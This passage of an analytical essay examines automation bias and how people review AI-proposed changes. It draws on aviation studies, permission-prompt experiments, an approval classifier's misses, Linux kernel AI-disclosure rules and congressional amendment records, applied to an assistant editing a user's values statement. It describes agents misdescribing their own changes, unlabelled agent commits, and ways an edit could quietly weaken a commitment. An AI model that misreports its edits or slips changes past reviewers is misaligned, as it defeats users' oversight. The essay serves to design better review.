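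Skitka gives the results in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

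Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. Most discussion of machine-proposed edits is about commission errors, where Ines accepts a bad sentence. But once an assistant is proposing edits, she may also stop rereading the lines it doesn't suggest changing, and an outdated line could remain for years.

The students thought the aid missed some events. They guessed that it announced about 81% of them, when it announced 94%. Those who made more errors tended to say that the aid let them offload responsibility. The students had some reason to rely on the aid, since the group with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and the group without it to about 84.

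Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explains such errors mainly through attention. People with several tasks watch the automated one less because it seems to be under control. The review found the problem in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. A permission prompt fits this account well because it interrupts someone who is concentrating on finishing a program.

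Language models have not changed the pattern much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. The half who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice.

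The size of the effect varies widely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. The 7% is low partly because the AI was right in some of the 560 assessments.

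Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. The supposed AI was correct on the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A user of a fairly good assistant will also see a run of correct suggestions followed by a bad one.

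The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. A designer can control two of these factors, and there is some evidence about what reduces the bias.

### Telling people to check, and showing them what to check

Simply reminding people to verify doesn't work. In a second simulator experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the automated aid. This made no difference to their errors, and neither did adding a second crew member or telling students that they must verify everything. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error in advance followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce.

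Better information seems to help reviewers more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the last step did not reveal. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different prompt.

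| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

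Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the groups were so small that the difference between the last two rows could be chance. For Ines, the fullest version would quote her sentence about Sundays and add that agents could now accept a Sunday meeting if a colleague marked it urgent.

Volunteers took about twice as long with the fuller prompts as with the short one, and rated the work much harder. They also refused more harmless requests. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the rates in the table still held, replacing the short description with the last prompt would stop about three more harmful requests. Reviewers would also refuse nearly 60 more harmless ones and spend more than four extra hours on the 1,000 requests.

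These rates probably wouldn't hold where harmful requests are rare. Even with the short prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did, and one obvious reason is that half the requests were harmful. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare. A good display is therefore most useful when people don't see it often.

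### Fewer requests, sorted by stakes

An assistant could save up its proposals and show Ines one review a month. Some evidence suggests that larger, less frequent requests would work better. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than commands, and the testers' attention seemed to fall as prompts accumulated. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to review the same changes one at a time or in a batch.

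Batching has two drawbacks. The old text, including any factual errors, stays in force longer. A damaging edit can also arrive in the same batch as nineteen harmless ones, so that Ines skims the page, sees her new job title and her daughter's new school, and accepts everything. A single "accept all" button would remove most of the benefit, so the review should let her answer separately for each change to a commitment, even if she approves the factual updates together.

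Sorting actions by stakes reduces the number of approval requests without making each one larger. In auto mode, routine actions skip review so that scrutiny can go to the few that could do real harm. A memory system could similarly hold back only the edits that affect a commitment. A rough sorter can err towards flagging actions for a closer look, as the classifier's first stage does with 8.5% of ordinary actions.

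Changes the sorter marks as minor get no human review, so a weakened commitment can get through if the sorter mistakes it for a rewording. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. People often talk ambiguously about their values, so Ines should be able to see a list of the changes the software made without asking and pull any of them back for review.

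### Having the person answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in 2021. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

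Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested a different kind of question with 214 people doing writing tasks in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Doing both seemed no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, though, so a company that relied on user preference would probably choose the less effective question.

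A question like that would suit the Sunday edit, which assumes that Ines wants to do what she has lately been doing. Asking her to name the assumption might be enough to expose it. Asking her first to write what Sundays are to her now, as Yun and colleagues propose, would also leave something to compare with her final answer. The pathologists who wrote down an estimate first still gave up correct ones for the AI's, so an initial answer doesn't always prevent this. But the researchers could count the reversals only because they had those first estimates.

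Written answers take effort, and an assistant can ask for only so much of it. Ines might happily write two sentences about her family twice a year, but she will type "fine" if the software requires them every week. Restating an outdated rule in her first answer may also make her cling to it.

### Planted edits and enforced delays

Anthropic's swapped prompt could serve as a safeguard as well as a measurement. Airport scanners similarly project images of fictional weapons into real luggage to keep screeners alert and record who misses them. An assistant could occasionally propose a plainly false edit, and if Ines accepted it, the software would give little weight to her other approvals from that session.

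Planting false test items in a values statement carries an unusual risk. Strandberg and colleagues found that a false record can pull people's opinions towards it, so a planted line saying that Ines is relaxed about Sundays might make her a little more relaxed about them. The safest test items would be absurd ones, such as a lifelong devotion to competitive yodelling, and the software should reveal them at once and never save them. However, absurd items detect only someone who isn't reading, not whether Ines would notice "keep" changing to "try to protect". She would also need to agree to such tests beforehand, and even then they might make her suspicious of honest proposals.

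Delays are easier to build. The software could disable the "accept" button for ten seconds, but people could spend that time looking at another window. *Stuck on Suggestions* also gives some reason to doubt that time alone is the problem. Experts under time pressure gave up correct judgements about as often as those without it, although their errors were larger. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the slower groups had more to read, so their better decisions don't show that slowness helped.

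A longer wait may be more useful for values. If Ines accepts a new sentence on Sunday night, when she is behind on her slides, it could take effect the following weekend unless she withdraws it. That would protect her from an edit that only suited her mood that evening. It would also delay a change she meant, and asking her again a week later would add another prompt to click through. Applying the wait only to edits that loosen a commitment would keep the number of extra prompts small.

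### What a classifier cannot approve

Anthropic's results are weak support for letting a second model approve edits to values as well, because blocking a destructive command requires no special knowledge of the user. Hardly anyone wants to lose a production database, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the data is gone. A classifier could flag that the Sunday edit is large, touches on family, or turns a firm rule into a loose one, but it can't determine whether Ines now agrees with the loose one.

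In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. When one user said "Clean up the PR", it treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. A model reading Ines's chats could make the same mistake. It might treat "I have to be flexible this quarter" as consent to an edit about flexibility, although the remark covers only one quarter and one job.

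A command can be checked against an instruction. An edit to the values statement can be checked only against the earlier text, which may be wrong, because the statement is itself the instruction that other software follows. If the classifier blocks a command, Claude can often reach the goal another way, but blocking an edit keeps the old sentence in force, which is also a decision about Ines's values.

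Hossain and colleagues suggest a better division of labour. Their monitor can return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and they propose sending the unknown cases to a person with a statement of what evidence is missing. For a values statement, a model could correct plain facts, block edits that come from someone else's email, and label almost every change to a commitment "unknown". Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. Ines's review may not be careful either, but only her answer can count as endorsement.

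## Software commits and code review: who wrote a change and who answered for it

Each of Claude Code's permission prompts covers a single action. Programmers have long kept fuller records of who wrote each change to a program's code, who reviewed it and who took responsibility for it. AI agents now write many of these changes, so software projects have already had to decide what to record when the author is a machine.

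### What a commit records

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a program that saves versions of a set of files. Each saved version, called a commit, contains a snapshot of the files, a message explaining the change, and the names of an author and a committer, each with a time. The author wrote the change, and the committer added it to the project's history. Git can compare a commit with the one before it and display the differences, called a diff, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one.

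A change's author and committer are often different people. In July 2026 Christian Brauner, who works on the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote a small change to the project's rules on AI tools. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, applied the change to a trial copy and sent it out for comment. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* therefore lists Brauner as the author, and Git would list Corbet as the committer.

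Git calculates each commit's identifier from the commit's contents and the previous commit's identifier. If someone altered an old commit, every later identifier would change, and anyone with another copy could tell. But Git copies the author's name from a setting that the user types in and doesn't check it, so Ines could commit under her neighbour's name unless the project required cryptographic signatures.

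The command "git blame" shows the author and date of the commit that last changed each line of a file. A programmer puzzled by a line can open that commit and read in its message why someone made the change. ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't let Ines look up the reason for a sentence about her in this way.

### Drafting, checking and answering for a change

Programmers often add more names at the end of a commit message, on lines with fixed labels.

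| Label | What the line means |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | This person certifies that they wrote the change or have the right to submit it under the project's licence |
| Reviewed-by | This person has examined the change and considers it ready |
| Co-authored-by | This person wrote part of the change |

In the Linux kernel, the author signs off on a change first, followed by each maintainer who passes it on. Brauner's commit carries sign-offs from Brauner and Corbet and three Reviewed-by lines. Yet Corbet wrote in the covering email, "I'm nervous about applying it still", wanting to be sure that other developers agreed with the policy. Corbet's sign-off was still accurate because it certifies where the text came from, but it would be wrong to treat it as an endorsement. Corbet's doubt appears only in the email.

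The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign off and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug may write the fix and the commit message, but it must leave both for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". It must also state what it could not do, such as test the fix.

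An AI can therefore draft an entire kernel change without being able to answer for it. Apart from legal reasons, maintainers need someone who can explain the change when it breaks a computer, and whom they can stop trusting if their changes keep causing problems.

A values statement also needs separate records of who wrote each change and who approved it. If the software stores only "approved by Ines", a later reader can't tell whether she wrote the sentence or just accepted it.

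### The Sunday edit as a commit

If Ines kept her values statement in Git, a good record of the edit might look like this:

```
Author:     Assistant
AuthorDate: Sunday 14 June 2026, 21:40
Commit:     Ines
CommitDate: Wednesday 17 June 2026, 08:15

    Loosen the rule about Sundays

Evidence: 12 conversations since January in which Ines
    was working on a Sunday.
    Not checked: Sundays when she did not use the assistant.
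    Effect: agents may accept Sunday work that someone
    describes as necessary.

    Signed-off-by: Ines

-I keep Sundays for my family, whatever the work.
+I try to protect family time but stay flexible when work needs it.
```

According to the record, the assistant drafted the sentence and Ines took responsibility for it more than two days later. The assistant used "loosen" in the title, where a less candid assistant might have written "clarify". The "not checked" line is adapted from the kernel's rule about untested fixes, and from it Ines would learn how one-sided the evidence is before she decides.

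Her sign-off should mean "I have read this and it is what I want", and the software should show her those words when she signs. A programmer's sign-off certifies the right to submit a change, but nobody doubts her right to change her own statement. Even with her sign-off, the gap between the two dates would show only how long the proposal waited, not how long she spent on it, which may have been two seconds on Wednesday morning.

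The same commit would be far less useful if the assistant worked through Ines's account, because both name fields would read "Ines" and the edit would look like her own work.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett studied 6,774 changes by five AI agents that popular projects had accepted (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026). OpenAI's Codex made 2,834 of them. It commits under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2% of those commits carry any mark of the agent, so someone with only the Git history would take most of Codex's changes for human work. The researchers could identify these changes only from GitHub, where the projects host their code, so they left Codex out of their analysis of who wrote each commit.

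### Where the name beside a line misleads

Git blame shows who last changed a line, which is often not the person who had the idea. One public blame view of the kernel's guidelines on generated content lists Dave Hansen beside each of the opening lines, including the blank ones and three rows of equals signs.

If the assistant turns Ines's statement into a bulleted list without altering a word, git blame will show the assistant as the last to change every line, including those Ines wrote. Git can partly correct this by ignoring changes in spacing and by skipping commits that someone has listed as pure reformatting. Neither option works if the assistant tidies the punctuation and softens a rule in the same commit, so an assistant should always commit the two kinds of change separately.

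The opposite mistake, crediting a person with the assistant's words, is just as easy to make. If Ines accepts the assistant's sentence and later changes "needs" to "requires", git blame will attribute the whole line to her, although the assistant chose twelve of its thirteen words. Under the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, a file that a coding assistant generated and someone then cleaned up still counts as tool-generated. But Git has no record of the file's origin unless the contributor provides one. Contributors may not remember it, since Zindulka and colleagues found that people are worst at recalling the source of work they shared with a chatbot.

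Blame also shows nothing for deleted lines. If the assistant deleted the Sunday rule, Ines could read the names beside every remaining sentence without learning that anything was missing. To find the deletion, she would have to search the older commits, and she would need a reason to do so.

Because a values statement is short, software can keep every version of each sentence, with the names of whoever proposed it and whoever accepted it, instead of just one name per line. It can also list deleted commitments beside the current ones.

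### Linux's short-lived AI label

Even a detailed record depends on people filling it in honestly. To encourage this, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI agent and model version. The request was part of the kernel's first rules on AI assistants, which Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux and Git, merged on 10 February 2026, according to the kernel documentation's history log.

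Brauner's July change cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), on the grounds that model names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies". Other developers wanted the label to include more information. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied to Corbet that it was easy to teach an agent to add what it had been used for, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Another developer, whom Brauner quotes in a mailing-list reply (2026), suggested a scale from translating the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

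A scale like this would suit values statements well. The single label "assisted" would cover both an assistant that corrected Ines's spelling and one that proposed removing her Sundays from the statement.

But nobody could make contributors admit to using AI. In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) quoted on the kernel mailing list, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that people can deny it, and that even many signs of AI use in a submission are not definite proof. Corbet mentioned at least one maintainer who was removing the labels before applying changes.

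Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October, about 10% of the 18,533 commits prepared for Linux 7.3 carried the label. Developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. The kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the rule, and the current documentation no longer asks for the label.

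Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, first defended the label on the mailing list, saying it was already useful for many changes, but later supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations were worth having even if some people ignored them. Torvalds rejected restrictions on tools and argued that what matters is whether developers understand what they submit.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. Losing that information matters in principle, but the label was already failing to provide it. If 40% of commits had involved AI and only 10% carried the label, a third of unlabelled commits would still have been AI-assisted, far too many for readers to take a missing label to mean "human". A values statement should therefore have an "origin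 unknown" option, so that old or pasted text doesn't count as Ines's own by default.

LPAR quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a change was made, but want this information in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of changes to reviewers. One developer argued on the mailing list that a cover letter allows more nuance and keeps the permanent history tidy. The reviewer then knows about the AI's involvement when deciding how closely to check the change, but someone reading the commit five years later may not.

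Ines is both the reviewer and the later reader, so she needs to know where a sentence came from when she reviews it and again when she wonders years later why it is there. Her software is better placed to record this than the Linux project is, because an assistant that edits a values statement can log its own edits automatically, while kernel contributors use AI on their own computers before anyone else sees the result. The software would still have to rely on Ines to report honestly any text she pasted in from another chatbot.

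Other projects also seem to put more weight on responsibility than on disclosure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

### Who reviews changes written by agents

On GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. Others can then comment on the diff before someone merges the change into the project.

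*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in fairly popular projects. 61% had no recorded review. Of those that did, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents, 10% only by humans, and 31% by both. Humans therefore took part in a recorded review of only about 16% of all the pull requests.

The researchers also compared agents with humans in projects that had pull requests from both, and the difference was much smaller there. The figures above may therefore overstate how readily people approve machine-written code with little scrutiny.

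| In projects with both kinds | Written by agents | Written by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| Reviewed by humans only (share of those reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Reviewed by humans and AI (share of those reviewed) | 34% | 22% |
| Reviewed by AI only (share of those reviewed) | 58% | 53% |
| With any human reviewer (share of all) | 30% | 31% |

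In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, the agents' requests were slightly more likely to get a review, and humans took part about equally often for both. In the remaining projects, where the data included only agents' requests, about 74% had no recorded review. The headline figure of 61% may therefore be due more to the kind of project that uses agents than to any special carelessness about their work.

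The content of the reviews differed more. When an agent had written the change, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% when a human had written it. Ines could similarly tell her assistant to shorten the new sentence without deciding whether it was true.

Review records can understate or overstate how carefully someone read a change. Duma and colleagues had to count a change as unreviewed when a maintainer approved it without comment, though the maintainer may have read every line. They also counted a bare "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", as human review, along with comments such as "thanks" and "done". An "lgtm" can still follow a careful reading. David Hildenbrand's whole reply to Corbet was "LGTM" and a Reviewed-by line, but the patch added two lines and removed six, and developers had been arguing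 about it for three weeks.

Review habits may also have changed since July 2025, when the part of the same dataset that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used ends. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed another collection of projects for longer. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly the 14% seen for human-written changes by early 2026. They note that another study found the opposite pattern in individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time, which would fit the fatigue that sets in with repeated prompts. Both findings could be true if more people began to review agents' work while each gradually paid less attention.

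Agarwal and colleagues also found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of the agent-written changes, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Someone who asks an agent for a feature and checks the result did not write the code, but is reviewing work they requested.

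Ines is in a similar position. She didn't write the new sentence, but the assistant based it on what she said and did. If the sentence makes a habit she has slipped into look good, she may be a poor judge of it, and no colleague will review it after her.

### Small changes and good explanations

Agarwal and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that a change's size, its spread across files and its presentation affect the reviewer's workload and how many defects the reviewer finds. Small, well-organised changes are easier to check. Rahman and colleagues found a similar preference in a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-written changes on principle and were willing to spend time on one if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence that it worked, and a human who would answer questions and maintain it.

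Rahman and colleagues call anything missing from this list "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply it. If the assistant proposes the Sunday edit without a reason, Ines has to work out what prompted it and what would follow from it, which she is unlikely to do on a phone between two meetings.

But counting words is a poor way to keep edits small. The Sunday edit replaces one line, while changing "I" to "Ines" throughout the statement would touch nearly every line and barely change its meaning. Kernel developers try to put one logical change in each patch, and the equivalent here would be one commitment per proposal.

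A clear explanation may also get a change accepted faster. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests from five agents and found that those with more structured descriptions tended to get quicker responses and decisions. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. Projects merged 82.6% of its requests and 43% of GitHub Copilot's, which also took far longer to settle.

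This is weak evidence that the headings helped. The comparison covers only five agents, and Codex also made smaller changes than the others. Among Codex requests that reached a decision, the median time was 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute, which is hardly enough to read a description and weigh the code. Many developers had probably looked at the work inside Codex before opening the request, or hadn't looked at it at all. Watanabe and colleagues don't claim that structure caused the faster decisions.

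Faster acceptance is good only if the explanation is accurate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which agents sometimes misdescribed their own changes. According to Duma and colleagues, the same study found that projects accepted requests with inaccurate descriptions less often and took longer to merge them, so reviewers, who can compare the description with the code, may notice some of the mismatches. Ines can compare "clarify the Sunday rule" with the diff only if the assistant shows her both.

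### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested whether merged changes later needed fixing by looking for a fix to one of the same files within 30 days. Two of the researchers judged by hand whether a sample of these pairs were genuine fixes, and an AI model then judged the rest. When the researchers checked the model's labels, 90% of the pairs labeled as genuine fixes were correct.

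Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of humans' changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39, so the true gap could be slight or quite large. Most merged changes needed no fix that the researchers could find. Today's agents are also much better than those of early 2025.

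It is less clear whether closer review would have prevented the fixes. Across all projects, agents' changes that later needed fixing had received slightly less review. But within a single project, changes with more review comments were more likely to need a fix, probably because people comment more on difficult code. The number of commits in a change best predicted a later fix. With the number of files held constant, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing one.

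Something similar may be true of Ines's statement. If she and the assistant go through six versions of a sentence before she accepts one, the software should probably ask her about it again after a month. A line she accepted without hesitation may also need a second look, because she may not have read it.

When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent made the fix 69.6% of the time and a human made it 27.4% of the time. This is convenient for programmers, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues warn that an agent that repairs its own work leaves no experienced person who could take over. Similarly, an assistant could add a line to the document describing Ines's values in March and correct it in May. The history would show both edits but no sign that she had noticed either, and she could gradually lose track of what the document says about her.

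### What code review can rely on

Code can fail visibly, by not running, failing a test or crashing on someone's computer. The kernel's rules for AI bug-fixing make use of this: before reporting a serious bug, the assistant should try to write a short program that triggers it. The assistant must then check that its fix works and discard any fix that doesn't.

No program can trigger the fault in "stay flexible when work needs it". The nearest equivalent would be to run an agent on a few sample invitations, with the old sentence and then with the new one, and show Ines where the results differ. She might see that the agent declined a budget meeting at ten on a Sunday under the old sentence and accepted it under the new one. Many people would find that easier to judge than two sentences side by side. But Ines would have to decide what the correct result is while looking at the results, whereas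 in a software test someone has written the correct answer beforehand.

Linux can also get useful second opinions from machines. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that several leading AI models now check each patch, partly so that one model's invented problem doesn't waste a maintainer's time. If three models independently report that a function reads past the end of a file, a programmer can check whether it does. Three models that read the same twelve conversations might all report that Ines is flexible about Sundays, but their agreement would mostly reflect the evidence they shared.

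The larger difference is that a code reviewer is usually not the subject of the code. A maintainer can reject a change to a disk driver without admitting anything about their own life, and reading the change won't alter how the disk behaves. Ines may accept the new sentence because it excuses the Sundays she worked, or reject it because it is embarrassingly accurate. Her husband could comment on the edit, as a Linux reviewer does, but he couldn't sign off on it for her.

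If a kernel change is bad, Git can restore the old lines exactly, and the program will behave as it did before. Ines can restore her old sentence just as easily. But if she has spent three months reading that she is flexible about Sundays, the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues suggest that her opinion may have moved towards the text, and Git cannot reverse that change.

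## Legislative amendment records: showing what a change does to the existing text

A bill that amends a law usually contains little more than instructions for changing it. A precise instruction such as "Strike 'shall' and insert 'may'" can turn a duty into an option, but someone who reads only the bill can't tell whose duty it was. Software shows programmers a change within the surrounding text, but in a legislature someone has to prepare that display, and members have had to pass rules requiring it.

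### Instructions that hide their effect

The US House of Representatives readopts its rules every two years, mostly by keeping the old ones and listing amendments. House rules aren't laws, but the House amends them with the same kind of instruction it uses to amend laws. The first amendment in the House's *H. Res. 8* (2021) is headed "Conforming change" and removes a subparagraph without quoting any of it.

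Another line of the same resolution, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *House Simple Resolution 8* (2021), adds three words to a rule about bills that have not gone through a committee.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| The instruction | "In clause 11 of rule XXI, insert 'the text of' before 'such measure'" |
| The rule before | The House may not consider the bill until "such measure" has been available for 72 hours |
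| The rule after | The House may not consider the bill until "the text of such measure" has been available for 72 hours |

*House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 117th Congress (2021-2022)* (Hudiburg, 2021) explains that the 72 hours now start when the House makes the text public. The amendment concerns how long legislators have to read a bill, but its instruction does not refer to time or reading.

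Larger changes can be just as hard to see. In Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019), Representative Tom Graves points out that a single line, "strike this", could remove 100 pages of law without members knowing what was on them. Ines would have a smaller version of this problem if her assistant asked her to approve "In line 4, strike 'keep' and insert 'try to protect'".

### The Ramseyer and Cordon rules

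Christian Ramseyer, a congressman from Iowa, complained in 1929 that members could not tell from a bill or its committee report what would change in the existing law. The House adopted his remedy that January. The Ramseyer rule, as described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents*, requires a committee that sends a bill to the full House to print the affected law in its report and mark the proposed changes. Ramseyer suggested striking through the words to be removed and putting the new ones in italics.

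The House corrected the rule in 1961. Until then, committees compared existing law with the bill as introduced, even if they had since rewritten it. Howard Smith, who chaired the Rules Committee, told members that this comparison was no use to them because it didn't describe the bill they were about to consider. Software could make the same mistake if Ines reworded the assistant's draft before accepting it. The display should then compare her old sentence with her final wording and omit the draft.

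In 1966 the U.S. House of Representatives accepted a report that showed only the subsection a bill amended. Rule changes in 2013 and 2015 required committees to show more of the surrounding text, and eventually the whole section, according to the House's annotated rule book, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. Ines needs the surrounding text too, because her line about not letting her team down looks harmless until she reads it beside a weakened Sunday rule.

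Any member can object that a report breaks the rule. In 1937, Jesse Wolcott of Michigan made this objection to the report on a bill about the National Education Association. The Speaker agreed after what he called "a very casual reading" of the report, and the bill went back to its committee. A report can break the rule by leaving out one minor and obvious change, but small punctuation errors in the comparison don't count. The House can waive the rule by unanimous consent or through the special rules it adopts for debating particular bills.

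The Senate's equivalent is the Cordon rule, named after Senator Guy Cordon of Oregon, according to Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*. The version in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* lets a committee skip the comparison by stating that this is necessary "to expedite the business of the Senate". An assistant with a similar exemption would probably use it whenever Ines was busy, which is when she is most likely to miss something.

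The most serious gap in the Ramseyer rule is that it covers only bills that specifically amend or repeal an existing law. In 1963 the House took up a bill about a war memorial on Corregidor, an island in the Philippines. One section would have abolished the memorial's commission when construction finished or on 6 May 1967, whichever came first. Existing law already set a different end date, and the committee's report printed it in ordinary type, as if the bill would leave it unchanged. Frank Bow of Ohio objected, but the Speaker overruled him because the new section stood on its own and did not specifically amend the old law.

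An assistant could weaken the Sunday rule in the same way, by leaving Ines's sentence alone and adding a new one, such as "In busy quarters, deadlines come first." A diff would show one addition and no deletions, so Ines might reasonably think her rule was unaffected. The assistant should therefore quote every existing line that a new one would limit, even if that line's wording stays the same.

Britain has no general rule like Ramseyer's, but bills there sometimes come with a Keeling schedule, which sets out an existing Act as it would read after the proposed amendments. The name comes from Edward Keeling, a member of parliament who pressed for such schedules in the 1930s. A Keeling schedule can be part of the bill itself, but government departments now often publish one separately as an aid to readers. A separate schedule has no legal force, so a mistake in it does not change the effect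 of the bill.

### A rule struck out in six words

A Ramseyer comparison describes the bill that leaves the committee. House leaders can revise the text before the full House considers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House* describes such revisions as ranging from slight to significant.

The House added clause 12 to rule XXI in 2017. According to the text in Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI*, the House could not consider a bill amending a law until a searchable comparison with current law was on a public website. If the bill differed from the version the committee had reported, a second document had to show those differences.

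In January 2021 the House abolished the requirement with the words "In rule XXI, strike clause 12." The line was headed "Comparative prints", so members could tell what it was about, but the resolution did not quote the rule it removed. The next subsection created a new clause 12 about committee hearings. Budget Counsel's page still gives the 2017 text under that number, with no note that the House struck it.

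A values statement could cause the same confusion if its software reused numbers. Suppose an agent declined a meeting in March "under commitment 4", and Ines deleted that commitment in May. If a line about exercise then became commitment 4, the agent's explanation would make no sense when she looked up the number. Each commitment should keep its label permanently, even after she deletes it.

The 2025 edition of the House's rule book does not list the requirement among the rule changes, so the House did not restore it that year. House committees still publish some comparisons. In May 2026, the House Rules Committee posted *Comparative Print* (2026), which compares a bill as reported with a later version.

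### How the House's software builds a comparison

The Clerk of the House, who manages its records, started a project to automate the comparisons required by the 2017 rule, and the project continued after the rule ended. It produced the Comparative Print Suite, which can compare two versions of a bill, show how an amendment would change a bill, or show how a bill would change current law.

Changes to current law are the hardest to show. The Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2020) describes software that first works out which provision a bill refers to, such as paragraph (1) of section 704(b) of the Homeland Security Act. It then interprets the bill's instruction, fetches the paragraph from a database, makes the change and displays the result.

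The developers collected 284,094 phrases from 28,014 bills and resolutions to teach the software the language of amendments. Slides from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) report that a vocabulary of 130 keywords covered 97% of the phrases, which leaves about 8,500 uncovered. Simpler software could match common patterns and skip the words it didn't recognise, but the Clerk's report warns that the skipped words might be important.

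Finding the current law is itself a problem, because the United States has no unified code. Bills amend the US Code, separate Acts and several other collections, so the project had to build its own database. Ines's assistant might have to do something similar if her values were spread over a memory summary, saved memories and custom instructions. It has to identify the text in force before it can show her what an edit changes.

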